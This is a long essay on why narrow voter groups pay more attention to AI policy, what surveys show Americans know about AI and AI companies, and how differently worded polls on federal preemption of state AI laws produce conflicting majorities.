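People with extreme views pay more attention because they expect a policy far from the one they want. This explanation holds only if each further step away from a voter's ideal policy hurts more than the last. If every step hurt equally, attention would depend on how strongly people felt, not on how unusual their position was. On AI, someone who wants to ban frontier models and someone who wants no rules at all are both far from any likely law, so both have reason to follow the details.

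Candidates have less reason to cater to small groups, so these groups too expect a policy far from their ideal and pay more attention. But their extra attention only partly makes up for their size. Suppose that 80% of voters want a rule with a strictness of 0, 20% want a strictness of 100, and voters' losses grow with the square of the distance between the policy and their ideal. If all voters paid full attention, both candidates would choose 20. Under one plausible assumption about how much effort attention takes, the minority removes 96% of its uncertainty and the majority 70%, and the policy moves to about 26. The minority has more influence than its numbers warrant, but the policy is still much closer to what the majority wants.

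Making a policy harder to follow helps the minority only up to a point. Once the majority knows only what it hears by accident, its attention can't fall any further. Making the policy even harder to follow then reduces only the minority's attention, and the policy moves back towards what the majority wants.

Less intuitively, the model predicts that governments will spend too little on public goods, even though these benefit everyone. Suppose that a government can provide a public good, levy a general tax, and give tax breaks to particular groups. Voters all want the same thing from the public good and the general tax, so they expect candidates to get these about right and hardly check them. Each group watches its own tax break instead. Candidates therefore underfund the public good and raise too much through a general tax that harms the economy, so that they can fund the tax breaks. They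 may even tax everyone and return the money to each group separately. Another policy could make every group better off, but no candidate gains by proposing it.

This result holds only when there are at least three groups. With only two, each would care as much about the other's tax break as about its own, and candidates would gain nothing by favouring either. The problem also gets worse as information becomes more specialised. When people got their political news from a general broadcast, they heard about favours to other groups while waiting to hear about their own. Now a screenwriter can follow only AI copyright disputes and never hear about those other favours.

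In a 2017 draft, Matějka and Tabellini gave defence and the justice system as examples of neglected public goods. Protection against AI catastrophes may be another, since everyone wants to avoid them and nobody can buy protection for herself alone. The model implies that the more voters agree about this protection and trust both parties to provide it, the less attention they will pay to it. But voters clearly disagree about how much protection is worth paying for, and by the same logic, this disagreement should attract attention.

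Voters also follow a famous incumbent more easily than an unknown challenger. The people who study the challenger are mostly those with high stakes, so the challenger has more reason to appeal to them. Matějka and Tabellini cite studies of US congressional elections in which challengers took more extreme positions than incumbents, as this predicts. Hu and Li's *The Politics of Attention* (2018) finds a different kind of extremism in a model where candidates have private policy preferences. As it becomes harder to follow candidates in this model, voters keep doing so only if the positions a candidate might hold differ enough to be worth distinguishing.

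The evidence that people with extreme views are more attentive is decent but indirect. Matějka and Tabellini used US election surveys from 2012 and 2016, in which people rated how often they paid attention to government and politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was about 0.6. People with extreme views on government spending scored 0.10 higher than others of similar age, income and education, and those with extreme views on civil rights scored 0.03 higher. Those who were extreme on spending, globalisation and civil rights together scored 0.12 higher, a fifth of the average. Allowing for party loyalty barely changed the results.

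These people rated their own attentiveness, so the figures don't directly measure their knowledge. Studies that measured knowledge of candidates' or legislators' positions also found that better-informed voters were more polarised, but it is unclear which causes which. Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg found that people with extreme views consume more news, and suggested that people treat repeated news reports as independent evidence, which makes them overconfident and extreme.

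There is less evidence for small groups. Matějka and Tabellini rely on a finding that ethnic minorities generally know more than other people about racial issues. They acknowledge a rival theory, which predicts that large groups will know more even though small groups have more reason to look for information. In that theory, media companies make more money from large audiences, so they cover what large groups want to know, which makes it easier for those groups to learn.

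### People who care about one issue

Political scientists noticed uneven attention long before anyone modelled it this way. In 1964, Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in surveys between 1956 and 1960. On some questions, most people's answers changed as if they were choosing at random, while a minority held steady opinions. He concluded that the public consists of many overlapping "issue publics", each a minority that follows one issue it cares about. Average knowledge of a subject can therefore be very low nationally even when a few percent of people know it thoroughly.

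Jon Krosnick developed the idea in 1990. He found that people who considered an issue personally important had more stable opinions on it and gave it more weight when choosing between presidential candidates. Most people cared this much about only a few issues. People who care about an issue can still be wrong about it, since someone who follows AI every day through a single newsletter can learn the newsletter's mistakes along with its facts.

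The best evidence that such minorities influence politicians comes from other fields. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) compared environmental spending under US state governors who could run for re-election with spending under governors barred by term limits. They argued that the wish for re-election led governors to use environmental policy to attract single-issue voters. But governors in their last permitted term have already won re-election, so they may differ in ability or donors from those who haven't.

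Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *The Tyranny of the Single-Minded* by using the staggered timing of Senate elections. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face re-election every two years. Researchers can therefore compare senators who are close to re-election with senators who are years away from it on the same vote, and can also follow the same senator through a term.

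*Guns, Environment, and Abortion*, a 2018 working paper, focuses on three issues that few Americans consider the country's most important problem. In the 2017 Gallup surveys it cites, fewer than 2% of respondents named gun control, fewer than 3% the environment, and fewer than 0.5% abortion. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, polls showed about 90% support for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate failed to pass them.

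As an election approached, Democratic senators became more likely to vote for gun rights and Republican senators more likely to vote for environmental protection. Retiring senators didn't change how they voted. The shift appeared only in states where the group of single-issue voters was medium-sized. This makes sense because a tiny group has too few votes to matter, and a very large one is worth pleasing throughout the term. An approaching election had no effect on abortion votes, where there are strong minorities on both sides.

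Bouton and colleagues consider money an unlikely explanation, because lobbying spending on gun regulation was about 2% of what the finance and insurance industry spent. The timing fits a minority of voters who watch how legislators vote and remember recent votes better than old ones. But the study didn't test what gun owners or environmentalists knew. They may have followed a cue, such as a rating from an organisation that reads the bills for them.

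### Who has reason to learn what about AI

A narrow issue bloc is a small group, organised or not, whose votes, money or lobbying depend on one issue. Several groups with a stake in AI fit that description to varying degrees, and their stakes give them reason to learn quite different things.

| Group | What it could gain or lose | Size | What it has most reason to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors | Revenue, share prices, costs of compliance | A few companies, many more shareholders | Legal duties and deadlines; whether a bill will pass |
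| People worried about catastrophe | In their view, everyone's lives | A scattered minority | What models can do; how companies test them; which rules are binding |
| Residents near data centres | Electricity bills, water, noise, local jobs and taxes | Small and local | Planning applications and power contracts |
| Parents | Children's safety and education | Tens of millions in the US | Which chatbots are safe; rules for products that children use |
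| Creative workers | Pay and control over their work | A small share of the workforce | Copyright, training data and contract terms |

Developers fit Olson's theory best. There are few of them, each has a very large stake, and each can employ people to read every draft of a bill. They also start with knowledge that others have to obtain from them. But in the voting models they have little power, because they account for few votes. An engineer with $5 million in shares has 50,000 times the stake of someone who would lose $100, but she has only one vote. If developers are powerful, it is mainly because of lobbying, money and expertise, which these models leave out.

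People worried about catastrophe, by contrast, can't expect to profit from a safety law, and each would be just as protected if others did the work. Like the voters who hope for great things from AI, they read about it for everyone's benefit. Both groups may know only the evidence their own side shares.

Residents near a proposed data centre avoid many of the problems Olson described because they live in the same place. They already know each other, the decision may rest with a county board, and a single vote is far more likely to matter in a local election than in a national one. They can become experts on the project's water supply without having heard of SB 53. Denise would join them if somebody proposed a data centre next to her pharmacy, and she would probably learn more about the project in a month than she has learned about frontier AI in three years.

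Parents have a serious stake, but there are so many of them that Olson would expect most to leave the work to others. Schools and parents' associations help because they already bring parents together for other reasons. Creative workers similarly benefit from their unions and guilds, which negotiated contracts long before generative AI and can pay lawyers to follow the technology. The EU's requirement that developers summarise their training material matters far more to an illustrator than a deadline for reporting safety incidents does.

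Groups can therefore know a great deal about AI policy between them without anyone knowing a whole bill. If a bill combines data-centre permits, child safety, copyright and incident reporting, each group will read its own part closely. The public-goods result suggests that provisions no group sees as its own will get the least attention.

Knowledge also gives a group no leverage over a candidate unless its members might change their votes. A group that always supports the same party has no such leverage in the general election, however well informed it is.

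### Why the models favour no side

The attention formula doesn't depend on whether a group is right. In the worked example, the 2% could be people with money in AI companies who want to block a safety law, or people who fear a catastrophe and want to block a federal preemption law. Suppose the preemption law would make AI services $5 cheaper for everyone else, and each of the 2% values the state protections they would lose at $100. By the same arithmetic, the preemption law fails.

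Whether that outcome is a distortion depends on whether the worried 2% are right about AI's effects. In Matějka and Tabellini's model, voters are unsure what the candidates will do, but they know how each policy would affect them. With AI, much of the disagreement is about the effects themselves. If the 2% are right, losing the state protections would harm the other 98% too, so a candidate who gives in to the minority benefits everyone, but if they are wrong, giving in leaves everyone else worse off.

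### When the advantage disappears

A small group's advantage shrinks when another small group wants the opposite. Suppose that 2% of voters would lose $100 each from a rule, another 2% would gain $100 each, and the remaining 96% would gain $5 each. If 80% of each small group pays attention, the two groups cancel out, and the large group decides the outcome even though only 2% of its members notice the rule. The rule passes because gains among the voters who notice exceed losses by about ten cents when averaged over all voters. If the small group in favor stood to gain only $90 each, losses would exceed gains by about six cents and the rule would fail.

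When opposing groups are evenly matched, politicians may follow their own views instead of the majority's. This is closer to what Bouton and colleagues found on abortion. Democrats voted for abortion rights and Republicans voted against them throughout their terms. Bouton and colleagues' model allows for this because its politicians have policy preferences, while those in Matějka and Tabellini's model want only to win. Frontier AI already has organised groups on opposing sides, so abortion may be a better guide to it than guns. But the sides would cancel out only if their numbers and intensity were similar.

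The advantage also shrinks when an issue starts to matter in most people's political choices. In the earlier example, voters with stakes of 2 and 1 had attention of 0.875 and 0.5. If a crisis multiplied both stakes by five, their attention would rise to 0.995 and 0.98, and the difference in their influence would almost disappear. According to the 2017 draft, recessions reduce the distortion of policy for a similar reason. Matějka and Tabellini add that less established candidates have a better chance of winning when stakes are unusually high.

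People pay more attention to an issue when it becomes salient, but they can still be wrong about it. After a serious AI incident, far more than a third of the large group might hear about a proposed safety rule. If many of them believe, as Denise does, that the state can already shut down a dangerous model, they may see no need for the rule and give its supporters no credit.

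## How much does the public know?

Nearly every American adult has heard of AI, and more than half say they understand the basics of how it works. When researchers test them with true-or-false statements about AI, they get about half right. Most of these tests cover how chatbots work and what mistakes they make. Surveys about the conduct of AI companies mostly ask whether people have heard of a name or a dispute, which is far easier to answer than a question about what the company did.

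### Hearing about AI

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 96% of 5,119 adults surveyed between 17 and 23 February 2026 had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot. In 2022 the figures were 85% and 26%. The share who had heard a lot grew by seven points a year until 2025, then by one point in 2026. Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable.

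People who say they have heard of AI may be thinking of different things. Pew also asked what technology first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. While 96% had heard of AI, 87% had heard of chatbots, up from 72% in August 2024. Roughly one American in eleven therefore knew of AI but not of the products that most of the news is about.

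In 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center twice asked a probability sample a similar question, with five possible answers instead of Pew's three. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" in February and March, and 43% in June and July, a difference well within the margin of error. Another third chose "a moderate amount", which Pew doesn't offer. Annenberg counts these people as highly aware, so its headline figure for the summer is 76%, while Pew describes about half of Americans as highly aware. Without that group, the two surveys agree closely.

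Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times. The correlation between each person's two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The standard deviation on this five-point scale was about 1.2, so a person's answer typically changed by about one point (1.2 × √(2(1 − 0.56)) ≈ 1.1), for instance from "a moderate amount" to "a lot".

Some people will have read a good deal about AI between March and June, yet the average fell very slightly, so many others must have moved down the scale. They can't have heard less about AI by July than they had by March, but they may have forgotten what they had heard, taken the question to be about recent weeks, or raised their idea of how much "a lot" is. The last possibility would also help explain why Pew's figure has levelled off while AI has taken up more of the news. In any case, "a lot" is a rough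 impression, so a difference of a few points between two groups shouldn't be given much weight.

Larger differences between groups are probably meaningful. In the summer wave, 91% of people who used AI often had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. The figure was 89% for adults under 30 and 69% for those 65 and over.

### Which companies people have heard of

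The companies are less familiar than the technology. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) describe a March 2026 survey in which 2,187 registered voters ticked the companies they had heard of on a list of eleven. At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Only 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI.

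The eleventh company, Moros, was fictional, and 1.8% claimed to have heard of it. Correcting for false claims at that rate lowers Anthropic's figure from 47% to 46% and xAI's from 15% to about 13%, so bluffing has little effect on the results. The format probably discourages bluffing, because people can leave a box empty without any effort or admission of ignorance, whereas people asked how much they have heard are more likely to claim a little.

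Ticking a company's name in a survey shows only that the name is familiar. Someone who knows Google for its search engine and Meta for Instagram counts as having heard of two frontier developers, even if she doesn't know that either trains AI models. Many people also know an AI product but not the company behind it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about products, with the developer's name in brackets, and found that 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

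The table puts the two surveys side by side, with the gaps between groups in the March one.

| Company | Heard of the company (March) | Heard of its chatbot (June) | Men minus women | Democrats minus Republicans | Postgraduate degree minus high school or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | 90% | 8.5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Nvidia | 54% | not asked | 25.5 points | 7 points | 25 points |
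| Anthropic | 47% | 51% | about 12 points | 20 points | 26 points |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 31% | about 12 points | 8 points | about 12 points |
| xAI | 15% | 51% | about 12 points | little or none | about 12 points |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a useful check on the effect of wording because the company and its chatbot share a name. Its recognition was 11 points lower in June, perhaps because Verasight interviewed all adults, not just registered voters, who tend to follow the news more. Recognition of the other companies was higher in June anyway, so the wording probably made the difference. Verasight's label for xAI's chatbot, "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)", also named the company's owner. A poll that asks voters about "xAI" and one that asks about "Elon Musk's AI company" would give very different impressions of how many Americans have heard of it.

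Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, by far the largest party gap. The company was then in a public fight with the Trump administration over military use of its models. That may explain the gap, but Alvarez and colleagues didn't ask where people had heard of it. Nvidia makes chips for AI, and people may also know it from computer games or the stock market.

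Differences by age are harder to interpret. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 29 points more likely than those aged 65 and over to say they had heard of DeepSeek, and 13 points more likely to say they had heard of OpenAI. But they were also 8 to 14 points less likely to tick the household names and 3 points more likely to tick Moros. It is hard to believe that so many young Americans haven't heard of Amazon. Some of them were probably answering carelessly, so the true gap for OpenAI could be wider than 13 points. Familiarity with OpenAI's product, ChatGPT, barely differed by age in Verasight's survey, at 90% of adults under 30 and 89% of those aged 65 and over.

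People can recognize the names of AI companies without knowing how the companies differ. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults speak their answers into a microphone in March and April 2026. One question listed six AI companies, explained which products some of them made, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say, which the report attributes to their not knowing enough to tell the companies apart. When asked about Elon Musk's ownership of Grok, people based their answers more on what they already thought of Musk than on anything about the chatbot.

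### Feeling informed

How much people say they know about AI depends a good deal on how pollsters ask. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 14% of adults said they knew "a great deal" about AI and 31% "a good amount". The other options were "just some" and "hardly anything". The top two answers totaled 45%, compared with 47% in April 2025, so Americans felt no better informed than a year earlier, even though many more of them were using AI for research and data analysis.

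In the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project led by Rutgers University, the share of adults who said they understood the basics of how AI works rose from 50% in late 2024 to 59% in July 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same period, but the difference in wording may matter more. "The basics" is a fixed and fairly low standard that a person can meet after a few months of using a chatbot, while "a good amount" is more relative, and people may feel there is more to know as AI becomes more complicated and more prominent.

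Confidence in using AI is also distinct from knowledge of how it works. A person can write excellent prompts without knowing how a chatbot produces its answers, and some people who do know never use one. In Pew's February survey, 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, but 51% didn't use them. Among those who did, a little over a third were highly confident.

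### Half marks

The Rutgers-led survey measured both perceived and tested knowledge of AI in the same people. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, 5,154 adults judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. On average they judged 48% correctly. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the average score was 49%.

The overall figures include the daily users, who were 27% of respondents, so it is better to compare daily users with everyone else. About 50% of the other respondents must have said they understood the basics, and their average score must have been about 48%. Daily users were therefore over 30 percentage points more likely to say they understood the basics, but they scored about one percentage point higher, which is roughly an eighth of a question on the 12-question test.

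Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concluded that using chatbots appears to increase people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. This may well be right, but a single survey can't establish that the use came before the confidence. People who already think they understand technology could be the most eager to take up chatbots.

The Rutgers-led survey used an opt-in sample, which probably contains too many AI users. In that survey, 27% had used AI almost every day in the past month, compared with 16% in Annenberg's probability sample that summer. If the true share were 16%, about 56% of Americans would say they understand the basics, instead of 59%, and the average score would barely change, so the gap between confidence and knowledge would remain.

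The meaning of a 48% score depends on which answers people could choose. If they could answer only "accurate" or "inaccurate", random guessing would score 50% on average, so the public as a whole would have shown no knowledge. If they could also answer "not sure", the score is a little better than it looks. Suppose that 48% of answers were right, 32% were wrong and 20% were "not sure". If there were as many lucky guesses as wrong ones, 32% of answers were lucky guesses, and people knew the answer about 16% of the time.

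The monitor's earlier test in late 2024 did offer "not sure" as an answer. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* describes eight statements, three of them true. The researchers rated 23% of respondents as having high knowledge (five or more correct answers) and 27% as having low knowledge (two or fewer). People who tossed a coin for every answer would have done better, with about 36% in the high group and 14% in the low one. Someone who guesses can therefore rank above someone who admits not knowing, so the labels measure an individual's knowledge less well than they appear to.

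Differences between groups who took the same test are more reliable, as long as the groups guess about equally often. In 2024, 29% of people with graduate degrees scored in the high group, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. So did 27% of people with incomes above $100,000, compared with 19% of those with incomes below $25,000. These gaps are modest, and whether voters had heard of Anthropic differed much more by education.

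### What people think a chatbot does

Average scores don't show what people get wrong about AI. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that asked what an AI does when it answers a prompt. Of the respondents, 28% chose the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% thought it follows a script.

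If people had picked at random among these three descriptions, a third would have been right. They did worse because so many chose the same wrong answer. Caplan worried about shared errors like this because they don't cancel out across a large population, although there is no sign that anyone believes the database description because it is comforting. The mistake is understandable, since search engines are a natural comparison and some chatbots do search the web before they reply.

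The mistake could still affect how they judge a policy. If a chatbot stored its answers in a database, its developer could find a dangerous answer and delete it, and an inspector could read every answer before release. A voter who pictures AI this way may wonder why developers need elaborate tests to find out what their own models will do.

Most Americans don't know what "LLM" stands for. In April 2026, YouGov asked about 1,000 of them and told them not to look it up (YouGov 2026). About a third (34%) correctly chose "large language model", 48% weren't sure, and about 18% were wrong. Daily AI users did only slightly better than the public as a whole, at 41%. The difference between generations was much larger, with 60% of Gen Z and 18% of baby boomers answering correctly.

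The YouGov and Rutgers-led results both suggest that using AI teaches people little about it, though in the survey Mishra discusses, frequent users did better on at least one question about how AI works. The two results fit the earlier prediction that people learn what their own use requires, since someone can get a recipe from an LLM without knowing what the abbreviation stands for. A low score on the question about the abbreviation is therefore no great cause for concern. A voter could be well informed about incident reporting and still not know what LLM stands for, and the 60% of Gen Z who do know may have learned it from a video.

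### What people know about AI's mistakes

The public knows most about whether to believe a chatbot's answers, which matters in everyday use. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 about hallucinations, the false or invented information that AI systems sometimes produce. They asked how far people agreed with several statements, five of which have a correct answer (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

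| Statement | Right | Neither agree nor disagree | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| An AI connected to the internet will never make things up (false) | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a question of fact (true) | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth (false) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
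| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 49% | 36% | 15% |

The report's summary mentions only the three statements with the highest scores. Two of these are that an AI "may" or "might" be wrong, which is true of nearly any source of information and easy to agree with. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which raises scores on true statements and lowers them on false ones. The last two statements, which only half of respondents rejected, are probably the better test because they express specific misconceptions.

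Even so, on average only 11% of answers were wrong, while 61% were right and the rest were neutral. This is probably because of people's experience with AI. 53% said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, more than the 47% who had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" and the 40% who said they knew what the word meant. Vocabulary tests can therefore underestimate what people know, since an accountant who has caught a chatbot inventing a tax rule knows about hallucinations even if she doesn't know the word.

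The difference between 61% here and 48% in the Rutgers-led survey doesn't mean that Americans knew more in 2025. The researchers used different statements and answer scales, and the average score depends largely on how hard the test is.

### Hearing about events

Surveys have rarely asked what people know about specific events at AI companies. The event they have covered best is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to give the military broader access to its models or lose a $200 million contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

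The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, was quick to ask about the dispute, polling 1,976 adults online on 25 February. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (ITIF, 2026) reports that 12% had heard a lot about it and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all", which leaves about a third in between. Awareness may have risen after the Pentagon formally acted against the company in early March.

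Verasight's June survey asked about a disagreement over whether an AI model was safe, and whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. ITIF's figure is also 56%, but it measures something different. Some of Verasight's respondents may have followed the story closely and chosen this answer to avoid picking between two institutions they distrusted.

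Slingshot instead described an incident to people before asking for their reactions. It told them that Grok had made and posted at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women, often without their consent, and over 23,000 of children. In their spoken answers, 13% said they hadn't heard about it. But Slingshot hadn't asked whether they had, and people who first learn of such an incident this way are more likely to express disgust than to mention that it is news to them. The share who hadn't heard was therefore probably higher than 13%, perhaps much higher.

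All these figures are self-reported, and people are likely to overstate how much they have heard, partly because following the news is respectable. They may also confuse one story with another, which would be easy to do with Anthropic's various disputes with the government. The fictional company on the voters' list provides some reassurance that people recognized the names they said they did, but it can't show whether someone who reported hearing "a lot" about the Pentagon dispute read five articles or saw one headline. ITIF could have tested this by asking which uses of its models Anthropic had refused to allow, then comparing the answers of people who said they had heard a lot with everyone else's.

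### Risk, conduct and the law

Of AI risks, companies and policy, these tests have covered only risks, and only everyday ones. Knowing that a chatbot can invent a court case is useful, but a voter can know that without knowing whether models can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Verasight asked how concerned people were about such dangers but did not ask what models had already done. Eom and colleagues came a little closer to testing this knowledge when they asked people whether they agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 42% at least somewhat agreed. The researchers treated this as an opinion, which was sensible because a system can follow its instructions and still do something that nobody intended.

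On company conduct, the surveys have measured whether people recognise a name or have heard of a dispute, but not what they know about the tests a company ran, the results it published or the promises it kept.

The surveys test knowledge of the law least. Rutgers didn't list its 12 statements when it announced the results, so one or two could concern regulation, but the other factual questions are all about the technology. Verasight asked whether companies should have to publish the results of their safety tests, but not whether people knew of any law that already required something similar. Denise could have answered every question in these surveys without revealing that she thinks California can shut down a dangerous model.

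Most of the surveys were also too early to cover the events that made frontier AI a political subject in 2026. Annenberg was still collecting responses for its summer wave when OpenAI's test led to the attack on Hugging Face, but its questionnaire didn't mention the attack. The Rutgers-led survey finished on 1 August, eight weeks before President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. All the respondents were American, so the surveys don't measure how much Europeans know about the EU's AI Act.

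## What do polls on AI policy mean when few people know the policies?

In November 2025, 71% of registered voters in one poll preferred a single national policy on AI to fifty state policies. In another poll that month, 57% of voters opposed letting Congress block states from regulating AI. Supporters and opponents of federal preemption could each claim public support. Both figures are probably accurate counts of people's answers, but the questions differed in ways that someone who hadn't followed the subject would easily miss.

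### Polls for and against preemption

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a Virginia think tank that researches marriage and family life, opposes preemption. IFS's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024. On 18 June 2025, YouGov asked them whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years". Of those surveyed, 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% weren't sure.

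Five months later, the idea was back in Congress, and the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) asked about adding such a provision to a military spending bill. Its *Poll* found 57% opposed, 19% in favor and 24% unsure. Opponents would have had a majority both times even if everyone who was unsure had been in favor. But IFS overstated the result when it claimed that majorities in both parties opposed the provision. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed, 25% in favor and 32% unsure.

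TechNet, a network of technology executives, wants a single national AI policy. Its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) lists every question that Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June 2025. Voters had to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", with no "don't know" option. 71% chose the national policy.

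By that point, TechNet had asked them how concerned they were that China could be winning the AI race, and whether a single national standard was important so that America could set standards for the world. After they chose, TechNet reminded them that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year, then gave them five statements in favor of national standards and a question about startups struggling with conflicting state laws. It presented the case for the states in one sentence, which said that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead the way. TechNet then asked them to choose again, and 76% chose the national policy.

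In its press release, TechNet (2025) wrote that voters preferred a national policy "after hearing about options for regulating AI development", though they had mostly heard arguments for one option. Those arguments raised support by only five points, to 76%, so the original question mattered more. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) repeated the exercise in November with nearly twice as many statements, and support for the national policy rose from 71% to 75%.

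Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, led 77 organizations in opposing the ten-year moratorium and commissioned Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the moratorium in that year's budget bill. It also reports that 81% agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

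In TechNet's June poll, 69% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and shouldn't set national security standards for AI. If both polls' samples represent the same electorate, at least half of voters would agree with both this statement and the one that 81% agreed with in the other poll (81 + 69 − 100 = 50). A campaign that publishes only one of the two results can make the public look much more decided than it is.

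### A floor or a ceiling

A federal AI law can set minimum requirements that states may exceed, or it can bar states from adding stricter ones. Congress can also stop states from regulating AI without setting any federal rules. IFS asked about this last option. TechNet asked about a national "development policy" without saying whether states could add to it or whether it would regulate AI companies at all.

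A voter can therefore oppose the moratorium and prefer a national policy without contradicting herself. If the June IFS and TechNet samples represent the same electorate, at least 26% of voters would have given both answers. Denise, the Fresno pharmacist, might well be one of them. She wants one set of rules for the whole country, but she doesn't want Congress to abolish California's rules before there is something to replace them.

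*National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports an online poll on 24 and 25 November in which 2,257 likely voters chose between two kinds of federal standard. 53% wanted a minimum standard that states could exceed, 34% wanted a single standard that states couldn't exceed, and 13% weren't sure.

TechNet had finished its own November poll on the 24th, and the two results are easy to reconcile. Suppose everyone who wanted a ceiling chose TechNet's national policy and the unsure split evenly. The national policy would then get TechNet's 71% if about 58% of the people who wanted a floor also chose it. They had no better option, since the only alternative was fifty states each mandating its own policy. The same opinions can therefore produce a majority for letting states go further in one poll and a large majority for "a single national policy" in the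 other.

Demand Progress's question wasn't neutral either. People reached it after reading Democrats' and Republicans' arguments about putting preemption in the military bill, and Democrats had also answered five questions that named President Trump as a main supporter. Only 1,529 respondents remained by then, presumably because the others had quit the survey. Near the start, before any mention of the parties, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. On the later question, 61% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose the floor. The party arguments probably account for some of the wider gap, though the wording had also changed.

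The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no stake in preemption, asked a probability sample in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. In the poll, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states, and 33% weren't sure. The federal government could take the lead while states also regulate, so this result doesn't show support for a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules.

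People are also much more likely to say they don't know when a pollster lets them. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, polled 541 registered voters on the same two days as TechNet's June poll. It asked whom they trusted most to make policy on issues such as AI, and the most common answer was "not sure", at 41%.

| Poll | What people chose between | Result | Not sure |
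|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Ten-year block on state AI rules, in the budget bill | 59% against | not published |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% states | no such option |
| TechNet, June 2025, after arguments | The same | 76% national, 24% states | no such option |
| Tech Oversight Project, June 2025 | Trust in the federal government, states or tech executives | 24% federal, 28% states, 7% executives | 41% |
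| IFS, June 2025 | Ten-year block on state AI rules | 55% against, 18% for | 27% |
| IFS, November 2025 | Block on state AI rules, in a military spending bill | 57% against, 19% for | 24% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Federal floor or federal ceiling | 53% floor, 34% ceiling | 13% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Federal or state lead | 52% federal, 15% states | 33% |

Most Americans want rules for AI, including federal ones, whatever they think of preemption. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In Demand Progress's poll, 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, and only 7% wanted developers to decide for themselves. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults called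 it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers don't settle the dispute about preemption, because federal rules could be either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not.

### Opinions on a law that didn't exist

In 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and three colleagues published the results of a survey experiment in the Cincinnati area. They told people that some wanted to repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, and asked whether they agreed. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the researchers first asked whether they had an opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found around the same time that about three in ten people gave opinions on real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them.

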